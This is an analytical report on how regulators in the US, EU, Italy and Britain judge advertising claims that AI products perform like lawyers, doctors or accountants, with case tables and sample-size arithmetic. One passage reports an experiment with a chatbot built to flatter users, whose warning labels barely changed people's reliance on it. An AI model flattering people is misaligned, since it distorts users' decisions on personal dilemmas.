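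The publisher had some evidence of quality, because lawyers had helped to write the questions and clauses. That would have supported the claim "contracts built from clauses developed with lawyers". But even a contract made of excellent clauses can be wrong for the client. A lawyer might discover that the designer had already sold the rights to her logo, or advise her not to sign anything yet, whereas a fixed questionnaire can reveal only the problems its writers thought of. To support "lawyer-quality", the publisher would have needed something like the blind comparison suggested for DoNotPay's letters, including some clients with unusual circumstances.

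The slogans may also have put the product's legality at risk. RAK Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021) objects that the Federal Court of Justice assumed customers did not expect anyone to examine their particular case, even though the publisher had promised an individual contract made in cooperation with a lawyer. That assumption is easier to accept for a product described as a form generator than for one advertised as a substitute for a lawyer. Luther similarly concludes that whether such tools are lawful depends partly on what customers expect, and advises companies to check their marketing carefully.

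### Italy and DeepSeek's warnings

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not telling users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority got no reply when it tried to notify the company, so it published the notice in its bulletin that June.

According to the decision in AGCM (2025), DeepSeek offered its chatbot free of charge and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The case therefore concerned missing information rather than boasts. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores in January 2025, but its website remained available. Under the chat window, it displayed "Generated by AI, for reference only". A similar line appeared in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. Both were in English, even when the user wrote in Italian.

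DeepSeek argued that these warnings were sufficient and that no company knew how to eliminate hallucinations. It nevertheless offered a set of commitments, which the authority made binding in December 2025:

- A permanent notice in Italian below the chat window, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The sign-up page carries a similar notice.
- An additional warning in Italian on answers about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects.
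- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, including the part about hallucinations.
- Work to reduce hallucinations, along with training in Italian consumer law for the relevant staff.

The authority closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. If the company fails to keep its commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and for repeated failures the authority could suspend its business for up to 30 days. The authority can also reopen the case.

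The new notice is clearly better than the old one. The old wording, "for reference only", is vague even to a fluent English speaker, and an Italian asking about a rash might not have understood it. But users still can't learn from the new notice how often the chatbot is wrong, or whether it is less reliable on law than on cooking. The warning on medical and legal answers is the most useful part, because it appears where an error could do the most harm. But since it appears under every medical answer, good or bad, it can't help users decide which ones to distrust.

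DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations could have been its most valuable commitment. Its *Formulario impegni* (2025) describes filtering unreliable material out of the training data, training the model on specially written questions and answers, and penalising invented content during further training. The chatbot can also search the internet for current information, giving priority to authoritative sources. These methods are sensible, but the company did not promise a particular error rate or a published measurement, and it has to report only that it has carried out the measures.

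A measurable commitment would not have been very expensive. Suppose that DeepSeek gave false information in 20% of its answers to Italian legal questions and wanted to show that it had reduced this to 15%. With separate random samples, it would need about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

questions before the change and 900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Asking both versions the same questions would probably require fewer. The authority considered the warnings sufficient by themselves and treated the technical work as a welcome extra, which may explain why it didn't ask for numbers.

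### Mistral, NOVA AI and a dispute over jurisdiction

The authority brought similar cases against the French company Mistral and the operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. Mistral argued in its defence that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate, according to AGCM (2026). It added that its help pages covered the problem and that its chatbot generally advised users to check answers or consult a professional where necessary.

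Users who know that chatbots make mistakes may still not know how often. The authority never had to decide this point, because Mistral also offered commitments. Mistral now warns users in its terms not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, such as that of a lawyer, tax adviser or doctor.

According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), NOVA AI's operator agreed to explain that its app only provides a single interface to other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. This could also matter for claims that compare AI with experts, because an app can cite a test of another company's model only if its customers get that model.

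Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that the DeepSeek and Mistral cases fell under its jurisdiction because both chatbots worked like search engines and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act. The competition authority tested this by asking DeepSeek how it was. The chatbot replied that it was well and asked the same in return, while Google's search engine responded to the same greeting with results about a song by Dalida. The authority concluded that a chatbot often answers without searching for anything, and that consumer law would apply in any case. AGCom has reserved the right to act, so a company that satisfies one Italian authority may still face action from the other.

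### British advertising rules

Britain has left the EU, and its advertising code is closer to American law on evidence. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before an advertisement appears, and it can treat a claim as misleading simply because that evidence is inadequate. Obvious exaggeration is allowed, as in the United States and the EU.

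The code has no special standard for AI. The tax chatbot's company would have to show the ASA evidence that the chatbot's advice was as good as an accountant's, and results on practice questions would probably not be enough. Comparisons with identifiable competitors must also be verifiable, as under the EU directive.

Advertisers also may not offer diagnosis or treatment for conditions that need medical supervision unless a suitably qualified health professional supervises the service. This could prevent a company from advertising an unsupervised chatbot that diagnoses heart disease, even if the chatbot had done well in a trial. The rule doesn't depend on the product's title, so calling it a "health companion" would not avoid the restriction.

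Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can't impose fines. When it banned advertisements for Babylon's GP at Hand service in 2018, the company only had to change them. The ASA can refer advertisers who ignore it to public authorities, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

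### Who has to prove what

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive mostly leaves the burden of proof to national law. In Germany, the party that sues must normally show that an advertisement is misleading, although courts demand sound scientific evidence from companies that make health claims. Article 12 requires every member state to empower its courts or authorities to demand evidence from a trader that a factual claim is accurate, if this is appropriate in the circumstances and takes account of the trader's legitimate interests. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority can treat the claim as inaccurate.

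Article 12 resembles the American reasonable basis rule, except that it doesn't require the evidence to predate the advertisement. The FTC asks what evidence the company had when it made the claim, while Article 12 lets a court or authority ask for evidence during the proceedings.

| Evidence for "as good as an accountant" | FTC | Article 12 of the EU directive | British advertising code |
|---|---|---|---|
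| A sound study before the launch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No evidence at launch, but a later study supports the claim | Already a violation | Probably acceptable | Already a breach |
| No evidence at any time | Violation | A court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate | Breach |

The middle row gives European sellers a reason to delay testing. Suppose a good study costs €180,000 and the company sees a 5% chance that anyone will challenge its advertisement. Testing only after a challenge would cost €9,000 on average. If the product then fails the company's test, the company may have to stop advertising and pay a fine, but by then customers may have relied on the claim for years.

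Waiting is riskier for AI products than this calculation suggests, because the company may have replaced the advertised model by the time someone challenges its claim. A careful company would at least keep a working copy of each version it sold.

Article 12 could be more useful to competitors than the Lanham Act, under which they must usually disprove the claim themselves. It applies in civil proceedings as well as to public authorities, so a law firm or bar association can ask a court to make the seller produce its evidence. However, a European judge may decide that demanding evidence is inappropriate, while the FTC's rule always requires a company to have it.

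The EU may revise these rules in its planned Digital Fairness Act. The Commission held a public consultation on the law from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Its preparatory work has focused on manipulative website design, addictive features, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, rather than on comparisons between software and professionals.

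In 2023 the Commission proposed that companies have an independent verifier check the evidence for their environmental claims before advertising them. Negotiations stalled in June 2025, partly over the burden on very small companies. A similar rule for AI claims would meet the same objection, since a start-up with five employees might struggle to pay for a trial comparing its product with accountants. Without a trial, it could still sell the product by making a more modest claim.

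## What the cases share and how much proof each kind of claim needs

Most of the companies in these cases had some evidence for their claims. The table compares each claim with that evidence and shows the outcome.

| Claim | Evidence the seller had | What was missing | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay: works like a human lawyer | None | Any test of the legal features | FTC | $193,000 payment and a 20-year order |
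| Workado: 98% accurate at detecting AI text | Students' results on research abstracts | Results on marketing copy | FTC | Order requiring evidence; notice to subscribers |
| Air AI: outperforms the average sales representative | None adequate, according to the FTC | Software that could reliably place a call | FTC | Ban on selling business opportunities; most of an $18 million judgment suspended |
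| Pieces: severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 | Its own error counts | A definition that hospitals could check | Texas attorney general | Duty to explain its metrics; no penalty |
| LexisNexis: "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Links to a legal database | Citations that always support the text | No authority | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam | A simulated exam | A representative group of candidates | No authority | None |
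| Babylon: advice on par with top-rated clinicians | 51 practice cases and 100 role-played patients | Real patients and more than seven doctors | No authority, on this claim | None |
| Microsoft: four times as accurate as doctors | 304 published cases | Doctors with references and colleagues | No authority | None |
| ScreenPoint: 12% fewer cancers between screenings | A trial with 105,934 women | A difference too large to be chance | No authority | None |
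| OpenAI: GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert | Blind comparisons with professionals, published seven weeks later | A win for GPT-5 in those comparisons | Florida | Lawsuit pending |
| Character.AI's "Emilie": a licensed psychiatrist | None | A licence | Pennsylvania | Lawsuit pending; company bankrupt |
| smartlaw: "lawyer-quality" documents | Clauses developed with lawyers | A comparison with lawyers' documents | Hamburg bar association | Court banned the slogans; product lawful |

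The most common fault is claiming more than the evidence supports. Several of these sellers could have fixed that by rewriting the advertisement without changing the product. Another fault is comparing the product with too few people, unrepresentative people, or people working without their usual tools. Almost none of the sellers separated serious errors from trivial ones, and Pieces, which did so, never explained its scale.

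Nearly all the gaps favour the seller. Carelessness alone would lead some companies to undersell their products, as ScreenPoint did when it confused percentages with percentage points, but such cases rarely come to light because people don't complain about understated claims.

Authorities have mostly won remedies where the seller had no test, relied on someone else's or didn't explain its figures. Four of the five claims on which no authority acted came with a detailed published study. Such a study may deter regulators from acting even when it doesn't support the headline claim, though there are other explanations. Microsoft wasn't selling its system, and ScreenPoint's customers can read the trial themselves.

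### What buyers understand by "like a lawyer"

There seems to be no published survey of what consumers expect from a product that works "like a lawyer". The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how people judge advice from different sources.

Researchers at the University of Southampton gave people legal advice written by lawyers and by a language model. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who did know were equally willing to follow either, according to Lawyers Weekly. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, thinks people may have liked the model's shorter answers and more complicated vocabulary. The experiments were small, but they suggest that many people already treat a chatbot's legal advice as equal to a lawyer's. An advertisement making that claim would reinforce a belief they can't easily test.

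In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a patient got advice from a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. Participants found the AI advice less credible, rating the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The gap between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance, so the word "nurse" apparently added no credibility.

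The medical title may have helped with participants who were sceptical of doctors. The more sceptical they were, the more competent they found the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT. The correlation was weak, at 0.18. Still, sceptics are less likely to have a regular doctor, so a product with a medical title may appeal most to people who won't check its advice with anyone.

Buyers also respond much more to a high accuracy figure than to how well it was tested. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to choose between labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Stating high accuracy instead of low raised the chance that patients would trust the app by 16.6 percentage points, while stating that it had been validated externally rather than only internally raised it by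 2.8 points. More than three quarters of the participants had a degree, and the general public would probably give validation even less weight. A company therefore gains much more from advertising a high figure than from testing it properly, which is a good reason to have a legal rule about evidence.

Disclaimers are unlikely to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to AI made no detectable difference. Stronger warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly but had little effect on whether people took the chatbot's advice. Even on the measure that changed most, a randomly chosen participant who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than one who saw no label only about 55%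 of the time. The result may not carry over completely from flattery to wrong answers about tax. But it fits the view of Celeste Kidd, a psychologist quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of AB 489, that chatbots create "an illusion that's very hard to break once cast".

A company could cheaply test what its advertisement conveys. Suppose the tax company shows 400 people the headline "Tax advice as good as an accountant's" and another 400 the headline "Answers to your tax questions". It then asks both groups whether they would expect the product to notice a problem they hadn't mentioned. The second group is needed because some people expect a lot from any tax software. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes, the comparison with an accountant created that expectation in about 25% of readers, give or take six points.

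That would probably be enough for the FTC. According to the FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a disclosure isn't sufficient if a significant minority of consumers still take a misleading claim from the advertisement.

### A flexible rule or the profession's own tests

The reasonable basis rule requires more proof when the stakes are higher, so it can cover both a photo editor and a prescription service. It also takes the cost of testing into account, so it needn't keep useful information from buyers. However, the FTC's health guidance adds that a high cost doesn't entitle a company to make any claim it likes.

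The drawback is unpredictability, a problem raised in the *Duke Law Journal* note. A start-up that tests its tax chatbot on 200 questions can't be sure whether it should have used 600. The agency could make the rule more predictable without making it rigid. The health guidance contains more than 20 worked examples, most about dietary supplements. A similar document on expert comparisons could show which experts to use and how much results can differ and still count as equal.

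Under the DoNotPay order, the relevant profession should also accept the testing method. This makes sense because accountants, for example, know which tax mistakes are expensive and which are cosmetic. A software company working alone might count both equally, or test only the questions that are easy to grade.

But professions compete with these products. A bar association that sues to stop a contract generator has a conflict of interest in deciding how to test one. Experts also disagree, as the financial analysts did when researchers graded their valuations against one another's. If acceptance required a professional body's approval, incumbents could block a good product by never agreeing on a test.

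The order's wording doesn't require such approval, so a company could hire individual accountants to write the cases and list the serious errors, and a statistician to set the sample size.

### Randomised trials for health claims

Under the FTC's health guidance, which covers apps and diagnostic tests as well as pills, companies need randomised, controlled trials on people "as a general matter" to support claims of health benefits. A trial can show whether patients do better because of a product. The chatbot trial found a gap between the models' knowledge and their users' decisions that testing the models alone could not have revealed. The FTC also expects researchers to choose their outcome measures in advance and to get a result that is large enough to matter to patients and statistically significant, which ScreenPoint's 12% is not.

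The rule about statistical significance fits products that claim to beat a placebo. A product that claims to equal a doctor needs a non-inferiority trial, which can succeed without a statistically significant difference between the groups. A regulator who applied the guidance to AI would have to allow for this.

Advertising lawyers have objected to the guidance. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the FTC abandoned a flexible definition of scientific evidence and now accepts only trials. This slightly overstates the change, because the guidance still allows high-quality observational research where experts accept it and a trial isn't feasible. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) reports that the FTC has also said not every health claim needs a trial. The guidance doesn't have the force of law.

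POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. The FTC ordered it to have at least two randomised trials before making any such claim again. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for one trial but rejected a blanket requirement for two. Judge Srinivasan reasoned that if a single large and excellent trial had already convinced the experts, requiring a second would only delay telling consumers about the result.

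Long trials are a bigger problem for AI products than for pomegranate juice because the product may change before the trial ends. The Swedish mammography trial began in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026, and many AI companies replace their models several times in such a period. Some trials can be much shorter. The chatbot trial measured what people decided at the end of a conversation, so researchers didn't have to wait for anyone to fall ill.

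Some health claims can also be supported without a randomised trial. If a company says that its software finds fractures as reliably as a radiologist, it can have both read the same X-rays and compare their answers with the true diagnoses. The company would need a randomised trial to claim that patients recover faster because a hospital uses the software.

### Banning credential words

A ban on words such as "doctor" is easy to enforce, but it rests on the assumption that the word misleads people even when the speaker explains it. *Palmer v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, involved three nurse practitioners with doctorates. One of them, Jacqueline Palmer, used to tell patients, "I'm Dr. Jacqueline Palmer. I'm a nurse practitioner." She stopped after California authorities pursued another nurse, Sarah Erny, who had to pay $19,750 in civil penalties.

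The judge relied on a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 39% of patients mistook someone with a doctorate in nursing practice for a physician, according to the AMA's *NPs appeal federal court ruling on who can say, “I’m a doctor”*. The AMA, which represents physicians, had filed a brief supporting the ban. Its figure is good evidence that the qualification confuses people, but it doesn't show how many would still be confused after an introduction like Palmer's.

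In Becker's Hospital Review's *California doctorate nurses can’t use ‘doctor’ title, judge rules*, the nurses' lawyer similarly argues that disclosure could prevent confusion without a total ban. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges titling restrictions against Nurse Practitioners* adds that dentists, vets and professors also call themselves "doctor". The nurses have appealed.

Their best argument, that they had earned the title, doesn't apply to a chatbot. A ban on comparisons such as "as accurate as a doctor" would be harder to defend, because some of these comparisons may be true. The experiment by Landrum and colleagues suggests that a title may persuade fewer people than legislators fear, at least when people know the "nurse" is software.

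### Lighter rules and truthful advertising

Many people who ask a chatbot about the law have no lawyer to compare it with. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, which the legal charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Many of their problems, such as housing and debt, largely fall outside legal aid. If strict rules on proof drove cheap tools off the market, some of these people would lose the only advice they can afford.

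However, only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. Those people have the most to gain from a cheap tool, but they also have nobody to catch its mistakes. A rule about claims needn't remove the tool, since a company without a study could still sell it as "explains tenancy law in plain English". Some people who would have benefited might ignore such a plain advertisement, but that harm is probably smaller than the harm of letting every seller claim its product matches a lawyer.

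American sellers also have a constitutional argument for lighter rules. Courts usually judge restrictions on advertising by the Central Hudson test, from a 1980 Supreme Court case. The government may ban advertising that is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict other advertising, it must have a substantial interest, such as the accuracy of commercial information. The restriction must directly advance that interest and be a reasonable fit for it.

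The test gives the tax company's headline little protection if it misleads people about what the company has tested. In the POM case, Srinivasan held that the First Amendment didn't protect the misleading advertisements, then applied Central Hudson to the proof the FTC had demanded for future advertising. The Constitution therefore restricts the amount of evidence an agency can require more than its power to require evidence at all. A rule that demanded two independent trials of every AI product would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, particularly if the seller would replace the model before the second trial ended.

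Regulators could instead require sellers to publish their error rates. Courts review some compelled disclosures under the Zauderer test, which is more lenient than the Central Hudson test and, according to LawAI, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements. An error rate might not qualify while companies disagree about what counts as an error. But a disclosure law can also survive Central Hudson. In March 2026, a court thought Central Hudson was the more fitting test for a California law on disclosing AI training data and still found the law likely to be constitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

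### Whether task tests predict practice

Sellers would save a lot of money if a test on prepared tasks could replace a trial with customers. The evidence so far is mixed. The chatbots did far better alone than when people used them, while the mammography software helped radiologists find more cancers.

Some tests are too flawed to predict much. Caban cites a review that found faulty tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In another study, agents' success rates changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

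Such faults can add up. Caban gives the example of a test that loses 30% of the useful information because of badly written tasks, 20% because the simulated customers are unrealistic and 25% because of unreliable grading. What remains is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%

Nobody can measure all three losses precisely, and Caban presents the formula as a rough guide, not a theorem. But it explains how a test can look acceptable at every stage and still predict performance poorly.

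A task test should best predict how a product performs in practice when customers give it the same input as in the test and use its output unchanged. Transcribing a clear recording comes close to meeting these conditions. The test is a much worse guide when customers have to supply the right facts or choose among several suggestions, as people with medical symptoms do. A seller can ask how much of the work testers did for the product customers will have to do themselves.

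### How many cases "as good as an expert" takes

Suppose experts get 90% of cases right, and a company wants to show that its product is no more than three percentage points worse. It gives one group of cases to the experts and another to the product. As in the test of DoNotPay's letters, a product at the limit should have a 2.5% chance of passing and an equally good one an 80% chance. The number of cases needed in each group is then

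n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,570

The margin has a huge effect on this number, because the formula divides by its square.

| Margin | Accuracy at the limit | Extra errors at the limit | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 100% | about 140 |
| 5 points | 85% | 50% | about 565 |
| 3 points | 87% | 30% | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | 88% | 20% | about 3,530 |
| 1 point | 89% | 10% | about 14,100 |

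A company can therefore make its test cheap by choosing a wide margin, so it should mention the margin in the advertisement.

A company has honest ways to save money on testing. A product that is really better than the experts needs fewer cases, about 510 per group if it gets 92% right. The company can also give the same cases to the product and the experts. If one is right and the other wrong on only 10% of cases, about 870 shared cases are enough.

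A product can match experts on average accuracy and still make rare, grave errors more often. Suppose the experts get 90% of cases right and make a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 cases, while the product gets 92% right but makes one in every 1,000. The product would almost certainly pass the test. It would make one or two ruinous mistakes on average in 1,570 cases, and none in about a fifth of such tests. Across 100,000 customers, it would make about 100 such mistakes, compared with 10 by the experts.

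By the 3/n rule, the company would need 30,000 cases without a ruinous mistake to show that such mistakes are rarer than 1 in 10,000. It could test fewer cases by concentrating on problems that could lead to a ruinous mistake, such as undeclared foreign income. Suppose one customer in 100 has such a problem. If the product handles 300 of these problems without a ruinous mistake, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%, and its overall rate below 1 in 10,000. This works only if the company knows how common these problems are and its experts have thought of most of them.

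### Who should pay for the proof

Since the Pfizer case, the FTC has made the seller pay for the testing. If accountants charge $150 an hour and spend an hour on each case, and two of them each take ten minutes to grade each answer, the 1,570-case test would cost the tax company about $390,000. At $15 a month, that is a year's revenue from nearly 2,200 subscribers. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to accept a five-point margin, which would reduce the cost to about $140,000.

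Sellers who pay for studies also control which results customers hear about. POM and its owners spent more than $35 million on over 100 studies. The company advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque, based on a study of 19 patients. It left out two larger studies, of 73 and 289 patients, that found no significant effect.

AI companies can do this much more cheaply because they can run a product through a new set of questions overnight. If a product is exactly three points worse than the experts, each test has a 2.5% chance of passing it. A company that ran 20 separate tests would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one, and could advertise that one. The FTC's health guidance recommends registering trials in a public database, and companies that claim their products match experts could register their tests the same way.

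A public body could spread the cost of testing across companies by keeping a secret bank of cases that accountants have already answered, so that each new company paid only for grading. It would have to replace cases regularly to keep developers from tuning their products to them. Companies probably won't fund such a scheme voluntarily, since patients in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues cared so little about outside validation.

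### When the model changes

The FTC's health guidance doesn't cover whether a study of one AI model supports claims about its replacement, but two of its examples are relevant. In one, a company advertises a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient", and the FTC advises the company to ask an expert whether the drink itself needs a test. In the other, a vitamin company relies partly on a laboratory study of a more concentrated formulation than the one it sells, and the FTC finds the evidence inadequate.

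By analogy, evidence should lapse when a change to the product could plausibly alter its answers. A new underlying model, new instructions or a different search system would count, but a redesigned menu usually wouldn't. Evidence can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed, because tax law changes every year.

The company doesn't need to repeat the whole study after an update. It can give the old and new versions the same cases and have accountants grade both, without asking other accountants to write new answers. If only one of the two versions is right on 6% of cases, about 520 cases would be enough to show that the new version is no more than three percentage points worse.

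But small losses could accumulate. A product that lost just under three points in each of five updates could pass every comparison and still fall from 90% to about 75%. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally compared with accountants, and repeat the comparison with accountants from time to time.

### A proposal for matching proof to claims

The table below is a proposal based on these cases, not a statement of the law. It uses the tax chatbot as an example.

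| Claim | Example | Proposed evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "Your certified accountant" | A valid licence, held by a person who takes responsibility for the advice | Any test score |
| Ability | "Answers tax questions like an accountant" | A blind comparison with accountants on several hundred realistic questions | A pass mark on practice questions |
| Reliability | "As reliable as an accountant" | A non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance, a separate limit on grave errors and new tests after major updates | An average score alone |
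| Substitution | "You don't need an accountant" | A trial comparing the product's customers with people who use accountants, including how often the product sends difficult cases elsewhere | Any test of the software alone |

The amount of evidence should also depend on the stakes. For software that retouches portraits "like a professional", a few hundred blind comparisons by ordinary customers would be plenty. A product that claims to replace a doctor should have a randomised trial with real patients.

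Many slogans, including "as good as an accountant's", make more than one of these claims. The seller should have evidence for every meaning that a significant minority of readers take from the advertisement. A survey like the one with 800 people could identify those meanings.

The evidence for substitution would be hard to get, and few current products could meet the standard. That strictness seems right when a seller is telling people to give up a safeguard. A seller can make the standard easier to meet by narrowing the claim to, say, people whose only income is a salary, because their returns are simple and an accountant would add little. It could also compare its customers with people who do their own taxes and advertise "fewer mistakes than doing it yourself", which is a more useful claim for buyers who were never going to hire an accountant.
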